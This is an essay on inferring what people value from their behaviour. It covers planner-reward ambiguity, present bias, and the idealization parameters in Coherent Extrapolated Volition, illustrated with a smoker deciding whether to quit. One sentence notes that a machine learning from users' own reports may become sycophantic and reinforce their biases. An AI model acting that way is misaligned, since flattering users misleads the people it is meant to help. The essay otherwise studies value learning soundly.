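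To check whether such inferences were reasonable, the researchers showed 120 people two earlier trips that suggested a preference for the cafe, then asked them to explain Alice's and Beth's routes. Participants gave the highest ratings to explanations about giving in to temptation or avoiding it. This shows that the model interprets behaviour much as people do, but not that the interpretation is correct. The model treats the undiscounted rewards as what Alice prefers and the discounting as something that keeps her from acting on those preferences. It therefore assumes that a preference for doughnuts at close range is a lapse, and people may share that assumption.

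Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference*, tried to avoid choosing a bias in advance. They trained a neural network to imitate a simulated agent's planner, then used it to infer the agent's rewards. This could work better than assuming the wrong bias, but the network planned less accurately than an exact method, and that loss outweighed the gain. They also had to assume either that the agent was close to optimal or that they already knew its rewards in some tasks. Without such an assumption, Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem would apply. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) reports that studies like this often find that building in known biases helps.

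More recent work has made the families of planners richer, but it still relies on outside assumptions.

- *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) infers which parts of a scene an agent attends to. It was reliable for simulated agents with 215 randomly drawn combinations of three attention biases, but the researchers supplied the reward function and left joint inference for later.
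- *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) infers both rewards and temperature from how soft-optimal players compete. It proves that both are identifiable only if the observer knows the overall size of the rewards, along with two conditions on the players' behaviour. Knowing the size does not settle the sign, so the observer also has to assume that λ is positive.
- Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, consider someone who starts out acting badly and improves with practice. They assume either that her average shortfall from the best policy goes to zero or that she becomes soft-optimal over time. They prove guarantees for some ways of inferring her preferences and show that other guarantees are impossible.

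*From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a user who repeatedly chooses among options with unknown success rates and learns from the results. Suppose one option succeeds half the time, but she mistakes 40% of its failures for successes. She will come to believe it succeeds 70% of the time. If she misreads every option in the same way, her choices will have exactly the same probabilities as those of an unbiased user whose options succeed at the rates she perceives. An observer who sees only her choices can do no better than guess whether she is biased, however long he watches.

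The observer can sometimes learn more by intervening, for example to detect confirmation bias, the tendency to discount evidence against what one already believes. Suppose a user strongly trusts an option and the observer makes it fail many times in a row. An unbiased user will eventually give up on it, while a user with strong confirmation bias will dismiss the failures and keep choosing it. Biechy and colleagues calculate how many failures are enough to tell the two apart with a given error rate. The test cannot detect the bias of a user who overlooks some successes but never misreads a failure, because she sees a run of failures just as an unbiased user does. Whether an observer could detect confirmation bias without intervening is an open question.

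This bias is easy to call a mistake because the option failed and she thinks it succeeded. This still assumes that she would rather base her choices on what happened, but few people would dispute that. A bias in how someone weighs the present against the future can't be checked against outside facts in the same way.

### Measuring present bias

Economists often describe present bias with two numbers. A reward today counts in full, and a reward t days away is multiplied by βδᵗ, where δ is a daily discount factor and β is an extra discount on everything that is not immediate. Suppose β is 0.7 and δ is 0.95, and that smoking one evening is worth 10 to the woman that day, while going without is worth 12 the next day. If the evening is today, she compares 10 with 0.7 × 0.95 × 12 = 7.98 and smokes. If it is 30 days away, β applies to both rewards and doesn't affect the comparison, so she compares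 10 with 0.95 × 12 = 11.4 and chooses to go without.

A single discount factor cannot produce both choices, because the choice today requires 12γ to be less than 10 and the choice a month ahead requires it to be more than 10. If the rewards do not change with the date, her behaviour rules out every planner with β = 1.

More detailed choices would reveal both β and δ. She would be indifferent between a reward of 10 in thirty days and one of 10/0.95 ≈ 10.53 in thirty-one days, which gives δ = 0.95. She would also be indifferent between 10 today and 10/(0.7 × 0.95) ≈ 15.04 tomorrow, which gives βδ = 0.665 and therefore β = 0.7.

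With ordinary records of behaviour, the rewards are unknown too. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov, 2025) proves that, for people who foresee their own present bias, any values of β and δ then fit the choices, each pair with its own reward function. Two suitable exclusion restrictions reduce the possible pairs to a finite number, but the data usually determine the product βδ much more precisely than either number alone. People use the product to weigh today against the future, while δ alone affects today's decisions only through what they expect to happen later.

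An observer who knows only that βδ is 0.665 cannot tell the woman from someone with β = 1 and δ = 0.665. Both would smoke today, but if they chose a month ahead, only the other person would still choose to smoke, since 0.665 × 12 is less than 10. Abbring and colleagues therefore suggest looking for such preference reversals. In Richard Thaler's example, people who would take one apple today over two tomorrow tend to prefer two apples in a year and a day to one apple in a year. Abbring and colleagues also suggest looking for people who give up later options without being paid to, because someone who foresees a reversal has a reason to prevent it.

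### Is β a value or a mistake?

Suppose the observer has done all this and knows that the woman's β is 0.7. There are still two ways to divide her behaviour into a planner and a reward function. On one reading, she wants r₀ + δr₁ + δ²r₂ + …, where r₀ is today's reward and r₁ is tomorrow's, but her planner wrongly multiplies everything after today by 0.7. On the other, she wants r₀ + 0.7(δr₁ + δ²r₂ + …) each day, and her planner maximises this without error.

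| | β is a mistake | β is part of what she wants |
|---|---|---|
| Her choice when the evening is today | smoke | smoke |
| Her choice when the evening is 30 days away | go without | go without |
| Value today of smoking this evening | 10 | 10 |
| Value today of going without | 11.4 | 7.98 |
| Effect of stopping her from smoking this evening | gain of 1.4 | loss of 2.02 |

Both readings give the same formula for how she chooses, so they make the same predictions in every environment. Her willingness to commit herself in advance does not distinguish them either. If she asks a friend to hide her cigarettes next month, she may be protecting herself from a lapse she foresees, or she may be imposing her present wishes on her later self, who will have to live with them. The friend needs to know which is true to tell whether he is helping her.

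Many economists who study present bias judge people's welfare by their long-run preferences, which means setting β to 1. One argument for this is that the woman would then be consistent, because she would go without whether she decided today or a month ahead. But she would also be consistent if she discounted every day by 0.665 and always chose to smoke, so consistency alone can't determine which of her two choices she should give up.

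Bernheim and Rangel (2009), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, try to avoid deciding what a person truly prefers. They count one option as better than another only if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. When the woman chooses between a reward of 10 and a larger reward one day later, this rule ranks the later reward higher if it is more than 15.04, because she then chooses it both on the day and a month ahead. If the later reward is less than 10.53, she never chooses it, so the rule ranks the 10 higher. For anything in between, including 12, her choice depends on when she makes it, so the rule does not rank the two options.

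The rule is cautious, but it gives no answer in exactly the cases where people disagree. More data does not help, because one contrary choice removes a ranking and no further choices can restore it. Bernheim and Rangel do allow an economist to set aside choices a person made while misunderstanding her options. That seems right if she misread the price, but it is much less clear that a craving makes her misunderstand anything. An economist gets the long-run answer by discarding the choices she makes during cravings, and the opposite answer by keeping only those choices.

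In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) criticize the whole project of correcting people's choices to recover their underlying preferences. They argue that it assumes each person contains a rational agent whose wishes are distorted by the person's psychology, and that psychology gives no reason to believe such an agent exists. If they are right, there may be no fact about whether β belongs to the woman's planner or to her reward function, though her friend would still have to decide whether to hide the cigarettes.

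### Statements, brain scans and source code

Asking the smoker what she wants provides evidence beyond her choices, but the observer still needs an assumption to interpret her answers. She may say in the morning that smoking in the evenings is a mistake, then say in the evening that it's her life and she enjoys it. Even if the observer trusts that she is sincere and understands her own wishes, he has to decide which statement to rely on. If he chooses the morning one because she is calmer then, he is assuming that calm people are better judges of what they want, which her statements alone can't establish.

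Asking users how things went also poses a practical problem when a machine learns from the answers, because it may become sycophantic and reinforce the bias it was supposed to detect. This is one reason Biechy and colleagues withhold users' own reports from their observer.

Brain scans could show how the woman comes to choose as she does, but to infer her values from them, researchers would need a premise about which kind of activity counts as valuing something. Suppose they found one circuit that responds only to rewards available today and another that responds to rewards at any delay. The first might be an impulse and the second her values. But the first might equally be where she registers that something is enjoyable, in which case overruling it would mean ignoring her enjoyment. Researchers work out what a circuit does partly by comparing its activity with what people choose and say,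 so their labels can carry over the same uncertainty.

Source code is the most complete evidence about a machine, and it can settle questions that behaviour leaves open. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) describes a medical AI system that chooses between two treatments and has learned exactly how each one works in its usual patients. The system might be using either of two models of the world, both consistent with everything an observer has seen. The models disagree about a new patient who is taking a drug that holds her blood pressure at a fixed level. One gives the first treatment a 20% chance of a good outcome and the second an 80% chance, while the other gives them 80% and 40%. Even an observer who knows that the system aims for good outcomes cannot predict which treatment it will choose, but he might find out by inspecting the program.

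Inspecting the program would help less with β. One programmer might store the rewards in a table and write a planning routine that multiplies all later rewards by 0.7. Another might leave the planning routine alone and put the 0.7 in the part of the program that calculates the machine's goals. The two machines would behave identically, and a programmer could turn one program into the other while tidying the code. An observer who calls the 0.7 a mistake in the first program and a value in the second has to assume that a number's place in the code shows whether it is part of what the machine values. If the programmer had marked the 0.7 with the comment "bug", the observer would learn only what the programmer had wanted.

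## What idealization parameters are and how they change the answer

The woman's friend still has to decide whether to hide her cigarettes. He can't tell from her choices or statements whether her present bias is a mistake. He could ask what she would want if she were in a better position to judge. Many philosophers think this is the right question to ask about a person's good, and some AI researchers have proposed that a very powerful machine should act on the answer. But there are many such positions, and she may want different things in each.

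### From requests to idealized values

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004), an essay on what goal to give an AI, describes a man called Fred who wants a diamond. Fred guesses that it is in box A and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would do what he asked without helping him. Yudkowsky uses "volition" for the sense in which Fred wants box B. Extrapolating a volition means working out what a changed version of the person would choose.

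Here the changed Fred knows one more fact, a change so small that we simply say "Fred wants box B". The change is much larger if we ask Fred, a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of computers, what the code of a safe AI should look like. He would need years of study and would have to answer moral questions that he does not yet know how to ask. By the time he could answer, he might have changed so much that today's Fred would not recognise him.

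A person's idealized values, V(θ, x), are what person x would want under setting θ, where θ lists everything we imagine changing about the person and their circumstances. If θ₀ changes nothing, V(θ₀, Fred) is box A. If θ₁ adds the fact about the diamond, V(θ₁, Fred) is box B. V differs from a planner, which turns wants into behaviour.

### The parameters

Yudkowsky's own setting has four conditions: people know more, think faster, are more like the people they wish they were, and have grown up further together. He applies them to humanity as a whole and wants the machine to act where the resulting wishes agree, but each condition also makes sense for one person. Each can also mean several things. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a reference page on the proposal, acknowledges that even a term like "know more" seems complicated and value-laden.

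One parameter is the information we supply. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, describes a long line of philosophers who hold that a person's good is what she would want if she knew what each option would really be like. They disagree about how much she has to know. According to Sobel, Bernard Williams required only that she have no false beliefs, while David Lewis required a completely accurate imagination. Someone who has never tasted pineapple might have no wish to, even though she would love it. If she has no false beliefs about pineapple, meeting Williams's requirement will not make her want it, but meeting Lewis's will, because she will accurately imagine the taste.

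How long and how fast someone reflects can also change the answer. Yudkowsky imagines someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks. With another week's thought, he would find, and prefer, a way to do it with three ropes and a teddy bear. More time also gives a person the chance to consider more arguments. In Arbital's example, a person who wants revenge on the Capulets might give up the idea after a long talk about what revenge does to civilizations. But longer reflection need not keep moving someone toward the same conclusion. The smoker might decide to quit after an afternoon's thought and change her mind again after a year's.

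A person encounters arguments and experiences one after another, so a setting also has to specify their order. If the smoker visits a cancer ward and then rereads her favourite novel, she may find its chain-smoking detective sad, but if she rereads the novel first, she may see some of his courage in the patients.

A setting can also change the person's character. Suppose Fred says he wants to kill Steve because Steve hurts people, but his real reason is that he hates Steve. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes one day to hate nobody. Yudkowsky supposes that Fred would be horrified by his plan if he hated Steve less, and therefore does not count the killing as part of Fred's volition.

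That seems right for Fred, but it is often less clear which part of a person should be removed. Arbital raises this problem for self-control, where someone has to decide which parts of the self should control which others. The smoker would get rid of her craving in the morning and her guilt in the evening. Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, discusses AI advisers that would help people become who they want to be. He points out that a person's picture of this better self may be incomplete or contradictory, and usually changes over time. If the smoker signs up to become a non-smoker and two months later would rather become someone who doesn't worry about smoking, the adviser has to decide which aim to serve. Lang calls this the Anchoring Problem.

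The company she keeps while reflecting is another parameter. Yudkowsky does not want to extrapolate the person she would become if she made all her decisions alone in a padded cell. People grow up among others, and he hopes this makes them nicer. But a year of conversation with people who have quit smoking might lead her to a different view from a year with the friends she smokes with outside the pub. Yudkowsky would allow some influences to be left out, such as the most appealing trash television, but that requires a view about which influences are good.

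Finally, the idealized person may choose for herself or advise the actual one. In Peter Railton's theory, something is good for a person if her fully informed self, considering her actual situation, would want her to want it. Norlin (1995), reviewing a critic of such theories, calls this informed self an "Ideal Advisor". The idealized woman no longer has a craving, so she would not choose nicotine patches for herself. But she knows that the actual woman will be shaking by noon, and would want her to have some.

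Even with only two options for each of these six parameters, there are 64 settings.

### Spread, muddle and distance

Yudkowsky introduces three measures of how an extrapolation turns out, which he calls ad hoc and expects to replace. Spread is unpredictability, as when there is a 30% chance that someone will want a banana tomorrow. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when someone would refuse the banana if he got it and complain if he did not. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as he is now. At a short distance, the person would readily agree once he heard the explanation. At a medium distance, he would need long education and argument before the result seemed obvious, and at a long distance, he would find it incomprehensible.

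The smoker's interest in patches, once she learns that they are safer than cigarettes, is a short-distance extrapolation. Her wish to spend her life in a monastery, if she would form it after forty years of meditation, is probably medium-distance at best. Yudkowsky thinks that a person helping a friend should stop where the friend would readily agree, because people are bad at extrapolating and too fond of running other people's lives. If the friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, the helper should accept that. Under this rule, the man with the woman's cigarettes may tell her about patches but may not act on what she would think after forty years of meditation.

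Yudkowsky allows a machine to extrapolate further, but more readily to prevent things than to promote them. Suppose our distant future selves have an 80% chance of valuing cheesecake enormously, for reasons we cannot understand. Yudkowsky thinks this may be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but is probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. This caution limits the harm from a bad extrapolation, but it does not help to choose between two settings that lead to equally clear and comprehensible answers.

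### Two arguments in two orders

Suppose the woman has no settled view about quitting, and that she is going to hear two arguments.

- The argument from craving is that nicotine has been making her decisions for her. It makes any case for smoking sound better than it is, so she should quit and be wary of such cases.
- The argument from fear is that dread of illness has been making her decisions for her. It makes any case for giving up a pleasure sound better than it is, so she should enjoy her cigarettes and be wary of such cases.

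Both arguments have some truth in them, and each gives her a reason to discount the other. Suppose her leaning starts at 0, with positive numbers for quitting and negative numbers for smoking. An argument normally moves her by 2, but if she already leans the other way, she discounts it and moves by only 1.

| | Craving, then fear | Fear, then craving |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0 | 0 |
| After one argument | +2 | −2 |
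| After both arguments | +1 | −1 |
| After hearing both again | +2 | −2 |

She ends up wanting to quit if she hears about craving first, and wanting to smoke if she hears about fear first. In either order, each further round moves her further in the direction she already favours, so her view is settled. She starts as the same person and has the same information, time and company in both cases. Neither order seems a better way to think, so both settings are defensible, but V gives opposite answers under them.

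She is not necessarily biased in discounting the later argument, because she has accepted an earlier argument for doing so. If the earlier argument is right, she ought to discount the later one. Under a setting that made her weigh both equally, she would move by 2 each time and finish at 0, undecided, in either order. But this setting changes how she reasons, and the change is not obviously an improvement.

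Averaging the two results also gives 0, although neither of the two imagined women is undecided. The numbers are invented, and experiments would have to test whether real people respond to arguments this way. The example only shows that even a thoughtful, well-informed person's idealized values can depend on the order of the arguments.

### Knowing everything at once

The order in which a person learns things would not matter if we could imagine her having taken in everything. Full information accounts seem to offer this, and critics attacked them on this point. Sobel (1994) concluded in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* that the approach is unworkable, and Loeb (1995) criticized it in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*. Looking back in 2009, Sobel says that he and the other critics could not see how anyone could have an accurate forecast of every life open to her.

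His example is a first kiss. To compare all the first kisses she might have had, the informed person would need to know what each would be like. But after the first few, she can no longer experience one as someone who has never been kissed. The same problem arises for the smoker, who cannot fully know both what it is like never to have wanted a cigarette and what it is like to enjoy one after thirty years of smoking. Wiping her memory between experiences might let her experience each one as new, but she would have to remember them all to compare them.

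*Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (Rosati 1995) considers larger choices, such as between a religious and a secular life. Each life would change what the person loves and hates, so she would be comparing the pleasures and pains of the different people she might become. It is hard to see whose standards she should use, since a nun and an atheist who both knew everything about each other's lives might each still prefer her own.

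Full information might also change the person so much that her opinion no longer counts. Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's argument that the limitations these theories remove play a fundamental part in how people come to value things. Someone who had vividly imagined ten thousand lives might find the smoker's worries about next winter too small to notice. Rosati makes a related objection, that these theories tie a person to her current motives even though her ideals may conflict with them. Beaulieu replies in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* that her ideals can be among her motives. This helps if she has definite ideals, but not if she is still working out what kind of person to be.

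In 2009, Sobel himself still considered some form of informed-desire theory the most plausible account of well-being. Railton's version avoids part of the problem, because an adviser can care about the actual woman's winter without sharing her worries. But the adviser still has to know what each possible life would be like for her.

### Three reasons why the answer may be unclear

When nobody can say what the woman would "really" want, it may be because the setting is incomplete. "What would she want if she thought it over?" doesn't specify how long she would think, with whom, or what she would hear first. In the example of the two arguments, we know exactly how she would respond to each order, but the question has two answers until someone specifies which argument she hears first.

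The setting may also be complete enough to determine an answer that nobody knows yet. Suppose the friend asks whether she would want a cigarette after six months at home without nicotine, in her usual company and with no new arguments. There is presumably an answer, and he could estimate it by studying people like her or find out by persuading her to try it.

Finally, even a fully described setting may have no definite result. Her decision might depend on a chance event, so that she has some probability of quitting but there is no fact about whether she would. We could then define V(θ, x) as the probability distribution over her choices. This doesn't work if the setting is impossible, as when we ask what she would prefer if every one of her possible kisses had been her first.

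A setting can also lack a definite result because the person's preferences are muddled. Arbital describes someone whose choices between three pizza toppings go in a circle, so they reveal no favourite. One suggestion is to ask what he would want after learning this. Arbital notes that his answer might depend heavily on how someone explained it to him, which is another detail the setting leaves out. In that case, it suggests simpler kinds of help, such as letting him choose from all three toppings at once.

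Yudkowsky's notion of spread does not distinguish between outcomes that are truly random, determined but unknown, or too hard to compute. The difference matters to the friend because he should find out more if he is merely ignorant, but there may be nothing more to find if the outcome is random.

*On the limits of idealized values* (Carlsmith, 2021) concludes that people cannot forever aim to approximate the self they would become in ideal conditions. They also have to create themselves, often here and now. This seems most convincing when there is no definite answer to what a person would want after ideal reflection, because then they can't find out by predicting themselves and have to decide.

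### Why idealize at all?

Given these difficulties, it may seem better to stay with what she wants now. Enoch (2005), in *Why idealize?*, argues that philosophers who ground a person's good in her desires have no good reason to idealize those desires. As Sobel reports the argument, Enoch compares idealizing a person to charging the battery in a watch. Charging the battery makes sense because the time does not depend on the watch. If the time were whatever the watch showed, a watch with a flat battery would also be right.

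If quitting is good for the woman regardless of what she wants, calm and information are like the battery, because they help her see a fact that is already there. But if her wants are what make things good for her, it is unclear why her actual wants should not count. Enoch agrees that actual desires often give implausible answers, and he grants for the sake of argument that idealized ones do better. But if we adjust θ until the answers look right, we seem to be relying on some other standard of what is good for her.

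That would be a serious drawback for these philosophers. As Loeb explains, people like to think that a person's good depends on something in herself, because otherwise she might have no reason to take an interest in it. Sobel answers that a good can suit someone who does not want it yet. For example, someone who would like butter pecan ice cream if she tried it need not feel that it has nothing to do with her.

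Sobel's main reply to Enoch also uses ice cream. To find out which flavour a person likes best, a careful tester has her rinse her mouth between flavours, makes sure she is equally hungry for each, and varies the order. He can do this without a winner in mind. He is trying to get right what each flavour is like for her, and her preference then determines which is best. Sobel argues that a desire based on a false picture is not really a desire for the thing as it is. If the woman refuses patches because she believes they cause cancer, correcting her needs no independent standard of what is good for her.

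Enoch exempts philosophers who openly set out to revise the ordinary notion of value, and Sobel points out that many idealizers do so. The rest of Sobel's reply did not persuade Enoch, who answered in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

Sobel's argument seems strong for the information parameter, but it does not justify the other changes as easily. Removing the woman's craving does not make her picture of smoking more accurate, and may make it less so, since a cigarette is different for someone who craves it. The argument also does not settle whom she should talk to or how long she should think once she knows the facts. Dorsey argues that both critics and defenders of idealization have overlooked how different its roles can be, so the parameters may need separate justifications.

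The ice-cream test's method also fails for the two arguments about smoking. The tester can safely prevent one flavour from affecting the next, because a lingering taste is not evidence about the new flavour. But if the woman accepts that craving distorts her judgement, that should affect how she hears the argument for smoking.

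## Which kind of ambiguity the choice of idealization parameters resembles

The friend who is holding the woman's cigarettes can now describe several settings of the idealization parameters under which she would want to quit and several under which she would want to smoke. His next step depends on why the settings disagree. If they differ only as two units of measurement do, he can use either. If one of them makes a false prediction, he should look for an experiment that would show the prediction is false. But if they differ as "pleasure" and "wish" did, he needs a premise about which of her attitudes are mistakes.

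### Four tests

Armstrong and Mindermann add planner-reward ambiguity to the representational and experimental ambiguity that Amin and Singh described. They compare the three kinds by whether observing the agent in more environments helps and by how much harm the ambiguity can do. Two further questions bring the number of tests to four.

- Does the ambiguity survive unlimited observation, meaning a perfect record of what the woman does in every environment that anyone could build?
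- Does it change what someone acting on her behalf should do?
- What removes it: a convention, an experiment or a normative assumption?
- Is there a hidden fact that the observer is trying to estimate?

| | Representational | Experimental | Planner-reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survives unlimited observation? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Changes what should be done? | No | Yes | Yes |
| What removes it | A convention, such as a scale from 0 to 1 | An experiment, such as a day when the shops have only patches | A normative assumption, such as "what she does during a craving is a mistake" |
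| Hidden fact? | No | Yes | Sometimes |

The first column fits a change of units exactly. Potential shaping fits less well, because it never changes the woman's own best choice but can change whether a friend would benefit her by moving her to another state overnight.

The entry in the last column is "sometimes" because whether a planner-reward pair describes something real depends on the case. In Armstrong and Mindermann's poker example, Alice might be running a program that judges her chances from the cards or one that judges them from Bob's manner. An observer who can't see the code doesn't know which program is running, but there is a fact about which one it is. The programmer who moved the factor of 0.7 from the planning routine to the goals while tidying the code did not change any fact of that kind.

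### Uncertainty within a setting and between settings

One question about idealization is what the woman would want under a given setting of the idealization parameters, such as six months at home without nicotine. Two different guesses about this contradict each other, and one would turn out to be wrong if she went through the six months and reported what she wanted. This resembles experimental ambiguity, although the experiment may be slow or unethical.

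The other question is which setting to use. Suppose the friend knows that she would want to quit after six months without nicotine and would want to smoke after a year of reflection. Both statements can be true together, and he still does not know whether to hide the cigarettes. His problem remains after all relevant observation, it affects what he should do, and neither a convention nor an experiment resolves it. This pair of settings therefore matches the planner-reward column on the first three tests.

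Some pairs of parameter settings give the same advice. The friend will probably give the woman the same advice on every choice she faces whether he imagines her after a year of thought or after a year and a day. If she reads English and Welsh equally well, the language of the leaflet about lung disease should not matter. Such differences are representational, and the friend can settle them however he likes.

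Other pairs of settings disagree about something, but not about the decision at hand. Infante and colleagues, the critics of correcting people's choices, mention energy markets in which competing suppliers sell exactly the same product under complicated tariffs, and customers often fail to choose the cheapest. Almost any improvement in a customer's information, patience or arithmetic would lead him to pay less for the same electricity, so an adviser can tell him to switch without deciding which improvement counts. The kind of ambiguity therefore depends on both the pair of settings and the decision. What follows concerns pairs that disagree about the decision.

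### From planners to distortions

A planner p turns a reward function R into a policy π, and the observer, who sees only π, looks for p and R. An idealization has the same form if we read it backwards. Write A for the woman's actual attitudes, meaning everything she now wants, fears and believes about smoking. As before, V(θ, x) stands for what person x would want under setting θ. Let D_θ be the distortion that turns those idealized values back into her actual attitudes. Then

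A = D_θ(V(θ, x)).

A person's actual attitudes, A, correspond to the policy, her idealized values to the reward function, and the distortion to the planner. Each setting of the idealization parameters has its own idealized values and its own distortion, which together produce the same A. Such a distortion always exists, because a function that returns A for every input will do, just as a planner can ignore its reward function. The requirement that the pair produce A therefore doesn't rule out any setting by itself.

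Some economists already work this way. Infante and colleagues call the method preference purification, a term they take from the philosopher Daniel Hausman. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, whom they cite, set four idealization parameters to their maximum when they describe bad decisions as ones that people would not have made with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control.

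Other economists write the distortion as a formula. Infante and colleagues describe a case from Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker in which a physician must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient who once answered a survey about risky treatments. The answers violate expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice under risk. Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker therefore propose fitting a model with biases to the answers, replacing the estimated biases with the values that expected utility theory implies, and using the corrected model to choose the treatment.

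Suppose a treatment has an even chance of adding ten good months and an even chance of taking away six, and the patient's survey answers imply that losses count double. The fitted model gives 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 2 × 6 = −1, so the patient would refuse. If the physician replaces the 2 with a 1, the result is 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 6 = 2, and she goes ahead. The doubling may distort values that treat gains and losses alike, or the patient may mind losing months more than he would enjoy gaining them, which would not seem irrational if his daughter were getting married in the spring. The survey answers fit both accounts equally well.

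Present bias works in the same way. A setting that removes the woman's present bias replaces her β of 0.7 with 1 and moves the 0.7 into the distortion. A setting that leaves her as she is keeps the 0.7 in her values, and its distortion does nothing. Under the first setting, the friend should hide her cigarettes for the evening, and under the second he should not. These are the two planner-reward pairs that fitted her behaviour before, so choosing a setting in this case is the same as choosing a planner.

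Armstrong and Mindermann briefly make the connection themselves. Their list of past attempts to derive a person's reward function from behaviour includes reflective equilibrium, in which someone adjusts her general principles and particular judgements until they fit together. They call all the philosophical proposals of this sort "underdefined and disputed".

### The argument in three premises

Present bias is a convenient example because economists can write both settings as values of one number. The general argument that the choice of setting resembles planner-reward ambiguity needs three premises.

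1. Two settings are two functions of the same facts about the woman, so no observation of her shows which one to use.
2. Two settings can give different instructions to someone acting on her behalf.
3. Each setting decides which of her attitudes count as errors, as a planner does.

If all three are true, the choice of setting survives unlimited observation, matters in practice, and calls for a normative assumption.

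#### Two functions of the same facts

Suppose five neighbours earn 10, 10, 10, 20 and 100 thousand a year. Their mean income is 30 thousand and their median is 10 thousand. A journalist with their complete tax records can calculate both figures, but the records do not determine which one he should print as the typical income. Similarly, a complete account of the woman would determine what she would want under every setting that has a definite result, but not which setting to use.

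The account would have to include how she would respond to arguments she has never heard and to going months without nicotine, which she has never done. Otherwise, it would not determine her idealized values. The premise therefore requires more than it seems to, because an observer who knows only what she has done so far may be unable to calculate either answer.

Infante and colleagues describe a real experiment with the same structure. Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler asked one group of students to choose between a coffee mug and various sums of money. They gave each student in another group a mug and asked at which of the same sums they would sell it. Both groups could leave with the same things, yet the median value of the mug was $3.12 for the choosers and $7.12 for the sellers. The researchers assigned students to the groups at random, so the difference probably came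 from how they put the question.

Infante and colleagues accept that the gap seems irrational, but point out that it doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low. Testing another thousand students would make both figures more precise, but an economist who imagines the students answering consistently would still have to decide which figure to correct.

If we put the woman in the improved condition and she is glad of her six months without nicotine, that is evidence about what she wants under that setting, which may be all the friend needs if he has already chosen it. But a second woman just like her could spend a year in reflection and be equally glad to go on smoking. An observer can test two reward functions in a new environment where they predict different actions, so at least one must be wrong. The two settings make no conflicting predictions, so no outcome for the two women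 could show that either setting is wrong.

Looking is also difficult in practice, because six months without nicotine will have changed the woman, and the friend can't return her to her starting state to try the other setting. If he then asks her which condition was better to judge from, she will answer from the condition she is now in.

The premise has a limit, because facts about her could determine the setting if the friend adopted a rule for choosing one, such as using whichever setting she would choose herself. That rule may be a good one, but he did not learn it by observing her, so it would function as a normative assumption.

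#### Different instructions

The premise is only that settings can disagree, so one clear case is enough. We already have one in the woman who might hear the arguments from craving and from fear in either order, though its numbers are invented. A field experiment by Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen suggests a more ordinary case. As Infante and colleagues report it, workers chose a free snack for delivery a week later. Some chose after lunch and others late in the afternoon, when they were likely to be hungrier. For the same delivery time, those who chose in the late afternoon were more likely to pick something unhealthy, such as a Mars bar rather than an apple.

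Suppose a caterer will bring a worker one snack late next Thursday afternoon, either an apple or a Mars bar. If we idealize the worker by making him calm and well fed, he will probably ask for the apple. If we instead make him imagine that afternoon accurately, he may well ask for the Mars bar, since a hungry person can imagine hunger better than someone who has just had lunch. Philosophers have recommended both cool deliberation and accurate imagination, but here they may lead to different choices.

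#### Which attitudes count as errors

The last premise is the least secure. It is true of some parameters and doubtful for others.

| Parameter | Example of a setting | What the setting treats as an error |
|---|---|---|
| Information | She knows the risks exactly | Wants that rest on false beliefs |
| Length of reflection | A year of thought | The opinion she formed in an afternoon |
| Order of arguments | Craving first, then fear | Nothing directly |
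| Character | No craving | The craving and what it makes her want |
| Company | A year among people who have quit | Perhaps the influence of her usual friends |
| Adviser or chooser | She advises her actual self | Nothing |

The order in which a smoker hears arguments affects which of her attitudes she comes to see as mistakes, even though whoever chose the order may have had no opinion about that. Neither order labels any attitude as a mistake at the start. But she comes to regard her fondness for smoking as an effect of nicotine if she hears about craving first, and her wish to quit as a symptom of dread if she hears about fear first.

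Asking the idealized woman to advise her actual self changes the question she answers, but doesn't sort her attitudes into sound and mistaken ones. If she has no use for nicotine patches herself but wants her actual self to have some, she hasn't corrected anything. This parameter doesn't correspond to anything in a planner.

Another difficulty is that idealization can add wants as well as correct them. If someone who has never tasted pineapple would love it, we can attribute her indifference to ignorance. But long reflection can also give a person a new want. A woman who comes to love the cello at sixty did not have a distorted love of it for the previous forty years. The equation A = D_θ(V(θ, x)) still holds for her, because a distortion can delete a want as well as weaken one, but "distortion" is then too strong a word. The premise seems right for settings that remove something from a person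 but strained for those that let her grow.

In settings of the first sort, economists disagree in the way the argument predicts. *Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics* identifies four axioms that underlie economists' definitions of welfare. According to its review, the approaches differ mainly in which of two of these axioms they use to infer what is good for people from how they behave. One requires that what is good for a person not vary with the context in which she chooses. The other is consumer sovereignty, roughly the principle that consumers' own choices should determine what is good for them. Both axioms are normative assumptions, and two economists with the same data can adopt different ones.

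### Where settings and planners differ

A planner is an account of how someone's mind works and can be true or false, whereas an idealization setting is something we choose. "She gives later rewards 0.7 of their long-run weight" describes the woman, but "imagine her without that discount" is an instruction. Yudkowsky makes a similar point when he says that nobody has a little display in the back of the neck that shows their volition, so someone has to define a procedure for working it out, which he calls a dynamic. Calling a procedure a "volition-extrapolating dynamic" does not make it a good one, and he gives the example of a procedure that replaces Fred with a potted plant and reads his wishes from the waving of its leaves.

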